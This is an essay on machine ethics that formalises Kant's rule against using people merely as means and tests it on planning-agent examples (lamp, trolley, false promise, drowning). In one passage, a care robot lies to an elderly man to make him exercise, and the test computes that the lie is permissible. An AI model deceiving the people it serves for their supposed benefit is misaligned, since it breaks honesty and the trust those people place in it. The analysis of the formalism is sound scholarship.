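# Formal Tests for Whether a Planning Agent Treats Third Parties Merely as Means

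## Kant's rule and the terms a formal test needs

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant argued that morality rests on a single supreme principle, the categorical imperative, which he stated in several versions. The second version forbids using a person merely as a means. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, rewrote it as a test that a computer program can run. The program takes a description of an action, its consequences, the people it would affect and its purpose, and determines whether the action is permissible. Related tests judge whole plans. These tests belong to machine ethics, a field that tries to give artificial agents explicit moral rules. They are useful for planning agents, which are programs that work out which actions will reach a goal, because a plan can reach its goal and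 still harm people who have no part in the task.

### What the sentence forbids

Kant's rule is to use humanity, in oneself and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means" (4:429 in the standard page numbering of his works). By "humanity" he means the capacity to set one's own ends and act on reasons. A programmer who wants to test for violations has to define what it is to use someone as a means, to use them *merely* as a means, and to treat them as an end.

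Kant defines a means as whatever makes possible the action whose effect is the end. By that definition, people routinely serve as means for one another. Kleingeld, in *How to Use Someone ‘Merely as a Means’*, repeats one of Kant's examples, in which you may use a mason to get a house and the mason may use you to get money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* adds waiters, who use customers to get tips, and passengers, who use bus drivers to cross town. Nobody in these examples wrongs anyone, because Kant's rule prohibits only treating people merely as means.

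Philosophers have long disputed what "merely" adds, and much of the dispute is about consent. Kant's best-known illustration is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay that he knows he will break. An honest borrower depends on the lender just as much and receives the same money, but the lender can adopt the honest borrower's purpose as his own. The liar intends never to repay the money, and the lender cannot go along with that while believing he is making a loan.

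For Kant, treating someone as an end requires more than not using them, so one can wrong a person without using them. His fourth example is a comfortable man who takes nothing from others and never helps them. Kant grants that humanity could survive if everyone lived this way, but he faults such people for doing nothing to further anyone else's ends. Kleingeld points out that a man who leaves a stranger to drown is not using the stranger.

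It is harder to say what counts as using someone than the waiter example suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers and foresees that the bombs will hurt bystanders. If using a person means intentionally doing something to them in order to reach an end, the pilot does not use the bystanders. By the same definition, an usher at a concert does use a spectator if she pushes the spectator aside to reach a child who is about to fall through a balcony railing. Many would deny this, since the spectator was only in the way. Some philosophers therefore add the condition that the user must intend the other person's presence or participation to help bring about the end. Under this condition, neither the bystanders nor the spectator are used as means, even if they are badly hurt.

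A *third party* is any person an agent's action affects other than the agent itself and whoever it acts for. An *uninvolved person* is a third party whose presence contributes nothing to the agent's goal.

### What a planner does, and what a test of it does

A planning agent starts from a description of the current state, a list of actions it could take, and a goal. The list gives the conditions each action requires and the changes it causes. The agent then searches for a sequence of actions that ends in a state where the goal holds.

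Suppose an office robot has to deliver a parcel to a desk on the fourth floor. It has no arm, so it plans to roll to the lift, ask a passer-by to press the button, ride up and unload. The cleaner who presses the button is a third party whose help the plan needs. On the second floor, a woman on crutches has to wait because the lift is full. She is an uninvolved person, since the plan would have worked just as well if she had not been there. The planner needed no information about her to find the plan, and it has no record of her delay unless someone included it in the description of the effects of riding the lift.

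A formal test is a separate procedure that takes a candidate action or plan, together with a model of the situation, and returns "permissible" or "impermissible". It does not search for plans itself. Every term has an exact definition, so two people who supply the same model get the same answer, and a critic can trace a bad answer to the line that produced it. Describing the same lift differently may well change the answer.

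### Causes, interventions and side effects

The model is a causal model, of a kind that the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed. It consists of statements that can be true or false, with an equation for each statement whose truth depends on others. Lindner and Bentzen use a reading lamp as their first example. The light is on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and the person can read if the light is on. Once the model's user specifies the states of the switch and the bulb, the equations determine the rest.

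An *intervention* sets one of these variables by hand, overriding the equation that normally fixes it but leaving its effects on other variables in place. For example, one can force the light off in the model while the switch stays pressed and the bulb stays whole, and the result is that no reading takes place. Forcing the light off changes nothing about the bulb, whereas finding the lamp dark with the switch pressed would be evidence of a broken bulb.

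A *but-for cause* is an actual event without which an actual outcome would not have occurred. Interventions give a simple way to find one. After confirming that both the event and the outcome occurred, we can cancel the event by intervention and rerun the equations to see whether the outcome still occurs. Without the press there is no reading, so the press is a but-for cause of the reading.

If someone is asleep in the same room and the light wakes them, the press is a but-for cause of the waking too. But the reader would still be reading if the sleeper had slept through the light, so the waking is a *side effect*, a consequence that is neither the action's goal nor a means to that goal. The light is a means, because without it the reader would not be reading.

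### The lever and the footbridge

Moral philosophers distinguished means from side effects long before anyone wrote the distinction as equations, and their standard illustrations are two stories about a runaway trolley. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other. In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the decision to a passer-by who can pull a lever to send the trolley away from the five and into the one.

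In the footbridge story, the agent stands next to a heavy man on a bridge over the line and can save the five only by pushing him off, so that his body stops the trolley. Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020) traces this version to a 1976 paper by Thomson, which also coined the phrase "trolley problem". In both stories one person dies and five live, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that many people think it is permissible to pull the lever and wrong to push the man.

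Since the numbers match, the difference may lie in how the five survive. Thomson proposes imagining that the one person had gone out of existence just before the agent acted. At the lever, the five would still live, because the trolley could take the empty side track just as well. On the footbridge, they would die, because there would be nobody to push. The death of the man on the side track is therefore a side effect of the rescue, while the man on the footbridge is the means of carrying it out. Foot had made a similar observation about her tram driver, who would not climb down and kill the man on the track if he survived by clinging to a foothold in the tunnel wall. She compares the driver with a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a rioting mob. The judge needs the man to die, so if the hanging fails he must arrange the death some other way.

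According to the doctrine of double effect, which rests on this distinction, it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would not be permissible to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The good must also be large enough to justify the harm. Philosophers still dispute whether the doctrine correctly explains the two stories. Foot herself came to prefer the explanation that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them. Thomson, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, decided in 2008 that the passer-by should not touch the lever after all. A program can still compute the causal difference between the stories, whatever moral weight that difference has.

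Thomson's check faces two difficulties, though. She changes the case so that the side track loops back to the main line behind the five. A trolley sent down it would kill them if the one man were not big enough to stop it. The agent now needs him to save the five, but Thomson doubts that an extra bit of track can make much moral difference. She concludes that her check is too simple an account of how an agent uses someone.

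The other difficulty is deciding what counts as the means. On the footbridge, the man's bulk stops the trolley, so strictly speaking his death isn't needed. Foot mocks this excuse with a party of cavers who dynamite a fat man stuck in the exit and explain that they only wanted him in small pieces. She says that blowing a man up and killing him are much too close to count as separate events. Someone writing a causal model still has to decide whether "hit by the trolley" and "dead" are one variable or two.

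### Fifty years of formalising Kant

Attempts to formalise Kant's ethics in logic are older than machine ethics. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, credits Kroy with partially formalising Kant's first and second formulations in 1976, using a logic of possible worlds. Olson objects that Kroy captured something closer to the Golden Rule, the advice not to do to others what you would not want done to yourself. Kant had rejected that reading in a footnote because a criminal could cite the Golden Rule against the judge about to sentence him.

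"Prospects for a Kantian Machine" (Powers, 2006) suggested three kinds of logic that might express the first formulation. According to Lindner and Bentzen, Powers worked out none of them in detail and built no program. Lindner and Bentzen chose the second formulation instead, and in 2018 supplied exact definitions and working software. Their rule, the *Kantian test*, is that an action must treat as an end anyone it treats as a means. They offer it as an interpretation of Kant definite enough to decide particular cases, not as the correct one. In 2019 and 2020 Lindner, Robert Mattmüller and Bernhard Nebel extended this kind of test from single actions to the plans that planning agents produce. Singh returned to the first formulation in 2022, using a theorem prover, and Olson's 2026 logic does so too.

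The two formulations call for different tests. The first, the Formula of Universal Law, concerns a *maxim*, an agent's private policy of doing some action for some purpose. A maxim passes if the agent could consistently will that everyone adopt it. The second, the Formula of Humanity, concerns how the agent treats people. Mougan and Brand (2023), in *Kantian Deontology Meets AI Alignment*, apply both to the lying promise. It fails the first because if everyone made lying promises, nobody would believe a promise and promising would become impossible, and it fails the second because it deceives another person into a situation they never agreed to.

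Olson's proof shows how much these differ in practice. Karli wants money to travel, so she falsely promises to repay her friend Jan. Olson replaces the names with variables and supposes that everyone who wants travel money makes somebody a false promise. Olson also supplies background facts, including that a promise brings in money only if the lender believes it, and that lenders believe such promises only where people do not break them. It follows that Karli's lie would not get her the money in that world, but in acting on her maxim she assumes that it will. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. Jan's loss plays no part in the argument. The difference is even starker in Olson's murder case, where killing a rival for a job turns out to be wrong because, if everyone did it, another candidate would kill Karli and she would not keep the job.

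In Lindner and Bentzen's version, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending never to return it. The action fails because two entries in the model record that both the borrowing and Bob's goal affect Alice for the worse. Olson objects that the moral verdict then rests on an informal and subjective notion of being affected. The objection is fair, since somebody has to write those entries and could write them differently. But without them, the model would not represent Alice as a person to whom something happens, and Olson's proof has no such entries for Jan. Whether a Kantian test could find anything wrong with the robot's trip to the fourth floor therefore depends on who described the trip and how. What must that description contain for the test to take account of the woman waiting on the second floor, or any other third party?

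## What the test takes as input

The Kantian test can cover a third party only if the description of the action includes that person and something that happens to them. Lindner and Bentzen call such a description a *Kantian causal agency model* and write it as a list of eight parts, (A, B, C, F, G, P, K, W). Their reading lamp example is simple enough to show all eight in a table. They print only the lamp's equations in symbols, but the other entries follow from their description in words. In the table, ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and := means that the statement on the left is true exactly when the formula on the right is true.

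| Part | What it contains | Reading lamp |
|---|---|---|
| A | Actions | *press* |
| B | Background facts | *bulbBroken* |
| C | Consequences | *lightOn*, *canReadBook* |
| F | An equation for each consequence | *lightOn* := *press* ∧ ¬*bulbBroken*; *canReadBook* := *lightOn* |
| G | A goal set for each action | for *press*: {*canReadBook*} |
| P | Persons, including the agent | the reader |
| K | The affect relation | (*canReadBook*, reader, +) |
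| W | Situations | *press* true, *bulbBroken* false |

The agent chooses among the actions but has no effect on the background facts. Everything in A, B and C is either true or false, so the model cannot represent a dim light or a one-in-ten chance that the bulb fails.

Each action has its own goal set, since an agent might do different things for different reasons. In Lindner and Bentzen's model of a drowning, rescuing Alice has the goal that she does not drown, and refraining has no goal. P has to include the agent because Kant's rule also covers how people treat themselves. Each entry in K consists of an action or consequence, a person, and a plus or minus sign. When Bob has a leg amputated to save his life, K has a minus for him for the amputation and a plus for his survival.

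A situation in W gives a value to every action and background fact, and exactly one action must be true. HERA, Lindner and Bentzen's Python library, reads the other seven parts from a text file and takes the situation from the user when the file loads. The file has a heading for the people affected, but no place to record why the user thinks they are affected.

### From a situation to its consequences

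For the lamp, we want the situation in which the agent presses the switch and the bulb works. Lindner and Bentzen set *press* to false here, but this must be a slip. In the next sentence they state that *press* holds and that the agent can read, and the equations make both consequences false if the switch isn't pressed. They also work the same example with the switch pressed in the conference version, so *press* should be true.

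The program then computes the consequences level by level. Level one contains the consequences that depend only on actions and background facts. In this example, the only one is *lightOn*, which is true because *press* is true and *bulbBroken* is false. Consequences on level two may also depend on level one. *canReadBook* is on level two, and it is true because *lightOn* is true. For a larger model, the program continues in the same way until every consequence has a value.

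This works only if no variable depends on itself through a chain of others, so Lindner and Bentzen exclude such cycles. Suppose a sensor turns the lamp on whenever the room is dark, and the room is bright whenever the lamp is on:

*lightOn* := ¬*roomBright*
*roomBright* := *lightOn*

Suppose a light is on exactly when the room is dark, and the room is dark exactly when the light is off. These two equations form a cycle that no assignment of values satisfies, because the light would have to be both on and off. Other cycles have two solutions, so a test could give two verdicts on the same action.

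An intervention is a set X of values that we impose on the model, and M[X] is the model after the intervention. A variable in X takes its imposed value, and every other variable follows its equation, or keeps its value from the situation if it has no equation. Forcing *press* to false therefore turns the light off and stops the reading. In the conference version, a variable outside X is instead true after the intervention if and only if it was true before. Taken literally, that rule would leave the light on and the agent still reading after we force *press* to false, and no event could cause another.

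The definitions imply that the test compares an action with its absence, even when the model lists other actions the agent could have taken, because cancelling one action does not make another one true. In the drowning model, cancelling *refrain* leaves *rescue* false, so Alice still drowns and the refraining is not a cause of her death.

### But-for causes and "direct" consequences

The but-for definition can now be exact. Let y be a variable or the negation of one, and let φ be any formula built from the variables. Write "M, a ⊨ φ" for "φ is true in model M when the agent does action a". Then y is a but-for cause of φ, written y ⇝ φ, if and only if both of these conditions hold:

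M, a ⊨ y ∧ φ
M[¬y], a ⊨ ¬φ

According to the first condition, y and φ both actually occurred. According to the second, φ fails once we force y to be false. (If the model already has interventions in force, we keep them, except for any that sets y to true.)

In the lamp example, *press* ⇝ *canReadBook* holds. So does ¬*bulbBroken* ⇝ *canReadBook*, because a broken bulb would also have prevented the reading. The working bulb is therefore also a but-for cause of the reading, although the agent did nothing to bring it about.

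Lindner and Bentzen then define a *direct consequence* of v as any consequence c for which v ⇝ c. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of "direct", by which the light is a direct consequence of pressing the switch but the reading is an indirect one. Under the definition, both are direct, and so is anything further down the chain. Suppose the reader finds a recipe, cooks it and sets off a smoke alarm that sends the neighbours into the street. If the model contains these steps, and the neighbours would otherwise have stayed in bed, their standing in the street is a direct consequence of pressing the switch. Neither the number of steps nor the choices other people make along the way changes this. The breadth of the term matters for third parties because under Reading 2, the wider of Lindner and Bentzen's two definitions of treating someone as a means, it is enough that a direct consequence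 affects them.

### Facts and judgments

Some of these inputs describe the world, so we can check them, for example by seeing whether the bulb works or testing the equation for the light by trying the switch. Strictly, though, Lindner and Bentzen intend the model to represent what the agent considers possible, so that an agent uses someone only if it knowingly affects them. A model could therefore be good in this sense even if the agent's beliefs were false.

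Besides an experiment, checking an equation requires a decision about which action counts as which intervention. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that interventions are operations on a model, while people perform actions in the world. In their example, Sofia predicts what will happen if Omar intervenes on one of two quantities. Omar tries several actions. Each result contradicts her prediction, and each time she replies that he did not perform the intervention she meant. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a circular standard, no experiment can falsify a model that fits the ordinary observations. Their proof concerns probabilistic causal models, but they think the same considerations apply to models made of equations. The problem is slight for a lamp but more serious for an equation like "the passer-by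 presses the lift button if the robot asks", where people could disagree about whether a recorded voice counts as asking.

Other inputs depend on the modeller's judgment. Inspecting the lamp does not settle which beings count as persons or which of its many consequences belong in C. The goal set should match what the agent is actually trying to achieve, but the program uses only the goals the modeller declares. The affect relation leaves the most to the modeller's judgment, because Lindner and Bentzen give no rule for filling it in.

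K is also coarse. Each entry marks an event as good (plus) or bad (minus) for a person, but not by how much, so the woman who waits two minutes for the lift gets the same minus as the man the trolley kills. A modeller can give one person both a plus and a minus for the same event, or leave the person out of K altogether.

This is the basis of Olson's objection that the moral verdict rests on a subjective notion of affect. Olson's own logic also depends on human judgment. Olson concedes that the logic may permit Karli's murder of Jan if the proof describes it as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", and that choosing the right description probably takes moral intuition. But that judgment is about how to describe what Karli does, whereas in K the modeller has to decide whether each event is good or bad for each person, which is already a large part of the moral question.

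### Computing the signs from a definition of harm

One could reply to Olson by computing the signs from a formal definition of harm instead of entering them by hand. Several such definitions exist, and they use the same kind of causal model.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if they would have been better off had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues replace "had not performed it" with a *default action* that the user chooses. They also need a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for the person. When nothing is left to chance, the harm is

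max{0, utility under the default action − actual utility}.

When chance plays a part, they average this quantity over the possible cases.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. With a second treatment, 80% of patients also survive, but the other 20% die from an allergic reaction to it. If the default is no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms the 10% of patients who die from the reaction but would have recovered untreated.

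*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses a *default utility*, d, instead of a default action. An event harms a person if the outcome's utility for them is below d and the event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The paper's notion of cause is more refined than but-for causation, though the two agree in simple cases.

We can try both definitions on the person the reading lamp wakes. We add the equation *sleeperWakes* := *lightOn* and give the sleeper a utility of 1 for sleeping on and 0 for waking. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, if the default action is to leave the lamp off, the harm is 1 − 0 = 1, and K should contain a minus for the sleeper. If the reader switches the lamp on at ten every night and we take that as the default instead, the harm is 0 − 0 = 0, and K should not contain the minus.

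The definition of Beckers and colleagues gives the same two answers. If the sleeper can expect an undisturbed night, the default d is 1. The actual utility is 0, which is below d, and pressing the switch rather than not pressing it caused waking rather than sleep, so the sleeper is harmed. In a hostel dormitory where nobody expects darkness before eleven, we might set d to 0. The outcome is then no worse than the default, so the sleeper is not harmed. All four calculations use the same equations and the same preferences for the sleeper.

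Both groups accept this dependence and regard it as an advantage. Beckers and colleagues note that a customer who leaves no tip plausibly harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Neither they nor Richens and colleagues give a general method for choosing the default. This is reasonable in a theory of harm, since people disagree about what others can expect of them. As a reply to Olson, it mostly moves the judgment from choosing the sign to choosing the default, which a critic can at least see and dispute.

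The list of alternatives can change the answer too. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, injuring its driver, Bob, who was not at the controls. The manufacturer's model contains only two options, the fence and a worse collision. On their definition, the car harms Bob but does not "strictly" harm him, because the alternative was worse. Bob says he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car strictly harms him once the model includes an alert.

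Each group also thinks the other's default gives wrong answers. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who prescribes the standard drug to a patient with a rare allergy. If the standard prescription is the default action, the doctor did no harm, no matter how badly the patient fares. Richens and colleagues answer that no action is harmful compared with itself, and that the natural comparison here is with no treatment. In their own counterexample, Alice keeps her golf clubs, not knowing that Eve will rob Bob unless he is holding one. For Eve's robbery to count as harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after being robbed. But then Alice, who owed Bob nothing, also harmed him, because he would have been safe with a club.

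Later definitions of harm still require a comparison. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the harm of a decision relative to a baseline decision, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm of one action relative to another. Comparing every action with every other may not give a consistent ranking, because *Counterfactual Harm* (2025), a paper on medical treatments, shows that such comparisons can be intransitive. Treatment A can come out better than B, and B better than C, without A coming out better than C.

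Even with the defaults settled, a definition of harm does not fit neatly into K. K also needs plus signs, because Lindner and Bentzen count someone as treated as an end only if a goal affects them for the better. Richens and colleagues define benefit as the mirror image of harm, but Beckers and colleagues doubt that this is always right. K also has a separate entry for each event, whereas these definitions usually compare how well off a person is overall. Bob is better off with the amputation than without it, so an overall comparison would remove the minus that Lindner and Bentzen give him for losing his leg. A utility function would also show how large each harm or benefit is, but K has no place to store that information.

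Someone would then have to assign a number to the wait of the woman on the second floor and decide what she was entitled to expect. If the robot takes the lift at that hour every day and the modeller makes this the default action, the harm is zero and she gets no minus.

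## How the test judges a single action

A minus for the woman on the second floor would not by itself make the robot's trip impermissible. The verdict also depends on whether the trip caused her wait, whether the wait helped the robot reach its goal, and whether any of the robot's goals is good for her.

### Ends, means and the verdict

Take an action a in a model M, and write Goals(a) for its goal set. Write v ▷ p if the affect relation K lists v as affecting person p, with v ▷₊ p for a plus and v ▷₋ p for a minus. Lindner and Bentzen say that an action treats p as an end if at least one of its goals benefits p and none of its goals harms p:

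End(p): g ▷₊ p for some g in Goals(a), and g ▷₋ p for no g in Goals(a)

Under Reading 1, the action treats p as a means if it causes something that affects p and that also causes one of the goals:

Means₁(p): for some v, a ⇝ v and v ▷ p, and v ⇝ g for some g in Goals(a)

Under Reading 2, it is enough that the action causes something that affects p:

Means₂(p): for some v, a ⇝ v and v ▷ p

The modeller picks a reading, N = 1 or N = 2, and the action is permissible if and only if this holds for every person p in P:

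Meansₙ(p) → End(p)

In both definitions of a means, v can be the action itself. Cancelling an action removes it, so the action is a but-for cause of itself. An entry in K for the action therefore counts just like an entry for one of its consequences. The sign of the entry makes no difference, so a person can be a means whether the action pleases or hurts them.

Means₂ is Means₁ without the final clause about goals. Everyone who counts as a means under Reading 1 therefore also counts as one under Reading 2, so any action that passes under Reading 2 also passes under Reading 1.

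Reading 1 also counts a person p as a means if the action brings about a goal g that affects p. This is because we can take v to be g itself. The action causes g, g affects p, and g is a but-for cause of itself, because g is true and forcing it to be false makes it false. Lindner and Möllney's *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* describes later software that also assumes everything causes itself, and discards any candidate solution in which something does not.

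A reader who turns on a lamp to read counts as a means to their own reading. This sounds odd but is usually harmless, because the goal that makes the reader a means also makes them an end. If a goal hurts someone, however, that person is automatically a means and cannot be an end, so an action that achieves the goal fails under both readings, even if nothing leading up to the goal affected them.

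### The lever

In Lindner and Bentzen's model of the lever, persons 1 to 5 stand on the main track and person 6 stands on the side track:

*survive1* := *pull*, and likewise for *survive2* to *survive5*
*survive6* := ¬*pull*

K gives each person a plus for surviving and a minus for not surviving. The goals of pulling are *survive1* to *survive5*.

If the agent pulls the lever, the first five people live, and each is both a means and an end. The only true statement that affects person 6 is ¬*survive6*, and pulling causes it, since person 6 would otherwise have lived. To check Reading 1, we force *survive6* to be true while the lever stays pulled. The other five still survive because their equations depend only on the lever, so person 6's death causes none of the goals. Person 6 is therefore not a means, and pulling is permissible. Under Reading 2, the death does not need to cause a goal. Pulling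 is impermissible because it causes person 6's death and no goal benefits person 6.

This calculation requires a small correction to the definitions. As printed, v ranges over actions and consequences, which include *survive6* but not its negation. Under that wording, the death of person 6 could not affect anyone, and pulling would pass under Reading 2 as well. Since Lindner and Bentzen themselves put negated statements in K, v must range over those too.

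The printed model's only action is pulling, so to judge refraining we have to add an action, *refrain*, that has no goals and does not appear in the equations. It therefore causes nothing that affects anyone. Accordingly, in the conference version of the paper, Lindner and Bentzen find refraining permissible under both readings.

They think Reading 1 is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by "using" someone, and that Reading 2 is closer to what some people expect of a Kantian ethics. They leave the choice to the modeller. For someone like person 6, whose presence contributes nothing to the rescue, the choice determines whether their death counts against the action.

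### Flowers for Alice

Bob gives Alice flowers because he wants to please Celia, who will be happy to see Alice so thrilled. Nobody is worse off:

*aliceHappy* := *giveFlowers*
*celiaHappy* := *aliceHappy*

K has a plus for Alice when she is happy and a plus for Celia when she is happy. Bob's only goal is *celiaHappy*.

Giving the flowers causes Alice's happiness, which affects Alice. If we force *aliceHappy* to be false, Celia is not happy either, so Alice's happiness causes the goal. Alice is a means under Reading 1, and so also under Reading 2. She is not an end, because the only goal concerns Celia. The action is therefore impermissible. If we add *aliceHappy* to the goal set and change nothing else, Alice becomes an end and the action is permissible.

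Lindner and Bentzen consider this a distinctive feature of their test. They say that utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect would both permit the gift, and that no other principle formalised at the time could condemn an action that harmed nobody. They also say that Bob acts immorally in the original version. Many people would judge him less severely, but the case isolates what the test measures, because only Bob's declared purpose differs between the two versions.

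Suppose instead that Celia is pleased to see Bob spend some money, so that *celiaHappy* := *giveFlowers*. Alice's happiness is now a side effect. Forcing it to be false leaves Celia happy, so Reading 1 permits the gift. Reading 2 still prohibits it, because Alice is affected and her happiness is not a goal. Likewise, a delivery robot that amuses a child in the corridor fails under Reading 2 unless its goals include amusing the child or benefiting the child in some other way. Reading 2 does not distinguish side effects that hurt an uninvolved person from those that please them.

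### Suicide and amputation

Kant held that suicide violates a duty to oneself. In Lindner and Bentzen's version, Bob is in so much pain that he wants to die:

*dead* := *suicide*

K contains one entry, which marks the suicide as a plus for Bob, and the goal is *dead*. The suicide affects Bob and causes the goal, so Bob is a means. Lindner and Bentzen give K no entry for *dead* because Bob's death destroys him, so he cannot gain from it. No goal therefore benefits him, and he is not an end. The action fails under both readings, and it would still fail if the plus were a minus.

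For the amputation, they rename the variables and add an entry:

*survives* := *amputate*

K now lists the amputation as a minus for Bob and his survival, which is the goal, as a plus. Bob is still a means, since the amputation affects him and causes the goal. But this time the goal benefits him and no goal harms him, so he is also an end. Amputation is permissible under both readings. Lindner and Bentzen note that the doctrine of double effect is stricter here because, taken literally, it never allows a bad means to a good end.

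The suicide verdict depends heavily on how the model describes Bob's purpose. Bob wants to die to escape the pain, but the model does not include relief. If the modeller adds a consequence *painEnds* := *suicide*, gives Bob a plus for it and makes it the goal in place of *dead*, the model has the same structure as the amputation, and the suicide passes. Lindner and Bentzen could reply that the plus is a mistake because nobody is left to enjoy the relief. That is a reasonable philosophical claim, but the test does not settle it, so the modeller has to do so when filling in K.

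The amputation also shows how little the test restricts what an agent may do to someone for that person's own benefit. If one of the agent's goals benefits a person and none harms them, no minus on any other event can make the action impermissible on their account. A surgeon who removes a stranger's leg to save the stranger's life gets the same verdict as Bob, whether or not the stranger agreed.

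### False promises and helpful lies

In the false promise, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and intends to keep them:

*bobKeepsMoney* := *borrow*

In K, borrowing the money and keeping it are both positive for Bob and negative for Alice. The goal is *bobKeepsMoney*. Borrowing affects Alice and causes the goal, so she is a means under both readings. She fails both conditions for being an end, because no goal benefits her and the only goal harms her.

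Either minus alone would have been enough for the test to find that Alice is treated merely as a means. If we delete the minus for the borrowing, she is still a means because the achieved goal affects her, and she still isn't an end. If we delete the minus for the keeping instead, the borrowing still makes her a means, and she isn't an end because no goal benefits her.

The model contains no promise, no belief of Alice's and no deception. Yet Mougan and Brand, like most readers of Kant, locate the wrong in deceiving Alice into something she did not agree to. To see what difference the omission makes, suppose that Bob is honest and always repays:

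*bobHasMoney* := *borrow*
*aliceRepaid* := *borrow*

Alice gets a minus for the borrowing, because she does without the money for a month, and a plus for the repayment. If Bob's only goal is *bobHasMoney*, the honest loan fails for the same reason as the dishonest one. It passes if *aliceRepaid* is also a goal. This is somewhat Kantian, since an honest borrower cares whether the lender gets the money back. But the model separates the two borrowers by a benefit to Alice, and whether Bob tells her the truth doesn't affect the result.

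A lie can also pass. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe a care robot whose job is to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise. He is unmotivated, so the robot tells him falsely that it will go to the junkyard if it fails. He believes this, starts exercising and becomes healthy:

*falseBelief* := *lie*
*motivated* := *falseBelief*
*exercises* := *motivated*
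*healthy* := *exercises*

The robot lies to make him healthy. Lindner and colleagues find that the doctrine of double effect prohibits the lie because it uses a bad thing, the false belief, to produce a good one.

That paper came before the Kantian test, but we can apply the test to its example. We count the false belief as bad for Mr Smith and his health as good for him. The false belief affects him and causes the goal, so he is a means. The goal benefits him and no goal harms him, so he is also an end. The lie is therefore permissible under both readings, for the same reason as the amputation. This result is awkward for a test named after Kant, who condemned lying. A modeller could make the test forbid the lie by declaring a goal that harms Mr Smith, such as deceiving him, but the robot deceives him only for the sake of his health.

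### The drowning woman and the wider duty

So far, the agent has always done something to somebody. Kant also condemned the comfortable man who never helps anyone, and Lindner and Bentzen represent him as Bob, who can either rescue Alice from drowning or refrain:

*drown* := *accident* ∧ ¬*rescue*

K has a minus for Alice if she drowns and a plus if she does not. Rescuing has the goal ¬*drown*, and refraining has no goal.

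If Bob rescues Alice, the rescue causes her survival, which is the goal and benefits her. She is both a means and an end, so rescuing is permissible. If Bob refrains, Alice drowns, but cancelling *refrain* would not save her, so she is not a means. She is not an end either, but the test only requires people who are means to also be ends. Refraining is therefore permissible under both readings.

Lindner and Bentzen accept that Bob does not use Alice. Kant distinguished strict duties, such as the duty not to make false promises, from wider duties, such as the duty to help others. Lindner and Bentzen represent wider duties with an additional rule, the *meritorious principle*: among the actions that pass the test, the agent should choose one whose goals benefit the most people. Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person and refraining benefits nobody, so Bob should rescue her. If several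 actions tie, the agent may choose any of them.

With the new rule, the two readings require opposite actions at the lever. Under Reading 1, pulling and refraining are both permissible, and the rule requires the agent to pull because pulling has goals that benefit five people. Without the rule, Reading 1 allowed either action. Under Reading 2, only refraining is permissible, so the agent must refrain.

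The rule depends on how many people an action's goals benefit, regardless of how much each person gains. Suppose Bob could also hand out two ice creams with the goal of pleasing two children. This passes the test under both readings. The children are both means and ends, and handing out ice cream does not cause Alice to drown, since she would drown without it too. Its goals benefit two people and the goal of rescuing Alice benefits only one, so the rule requires Bob to hand out the ice creams. A robot with two parcels to deliver would likewise be required to deliver them and leave Alice in the water.

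Lindner and Bentzen mention another condition one could find in Kant, which is to prevent as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances. They observe that it gives the same answer as their own rule in the drowning case. The two conditions conflict in the ice cream case, and the paper provides no way to decide which should prevail.

### Two ways to write an omission

The drowning verdict depends on a choice of notation. Exactly one action must be true in every situation, so with two actions available, Bob refrains exactly when he does not rescue. It seems harmless to replace ¬*rescue* with *refrain*:

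*drown* := *accident* ∧ *refrain*

Assuming the accident has happened, the two equations give these results:

| True actions | *drown* if written with ¬*rescue* | *drown* if written with *refrain* |
|---|---|---|
| *rescue* only | false | false |
| *refrain* only | true | true |
| neither | true | false |

The equations agree in both situations the model allows, where Bob takes exactly one action. They disagree if he takes neither action or both, which the model excludes. A but-for claim about what Bob did cancels his one action by intervention, leaving him taking neither, so every such claim compares one of the first two rows with the last.

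With the new equation, Alice drowns if Bob refrains, and she does not drown once we cancel the refraining. Refraining now causes her death, so she is a means under Reading 2. Since refraining has no goal, nobody can be an end, and refraining is impermissible. This conclusion follows from Lindner and Bentzen's definitions, though they do not draw it. Bob's wider duty to help Alice has become a strict duty, although we have not changed what he can do or what happens when he does it.

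Reading 1 still permits refraining because refraining has no goals, not because it is an omission. Under this reading, treating someone as a means requires a cause of some goal, so an action without goals can never treat anyone as a means, no matter what it does to them. A man who drops a brick from a bridge for no purpose passes even if it lands on someone. Under Reading 2, an action without goals fails as soon as it affects anybody.

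Oddly, the new equation also means that the rescue no longer counts as a cause of Alice's survival. If Bob rescues her and we cancel the rescue, she still does not drown, because cancelling it does not make him refrain. She is therefore no longer a means. The rescue is still permissible, and would be even if she were a means, because its goal benefits her.

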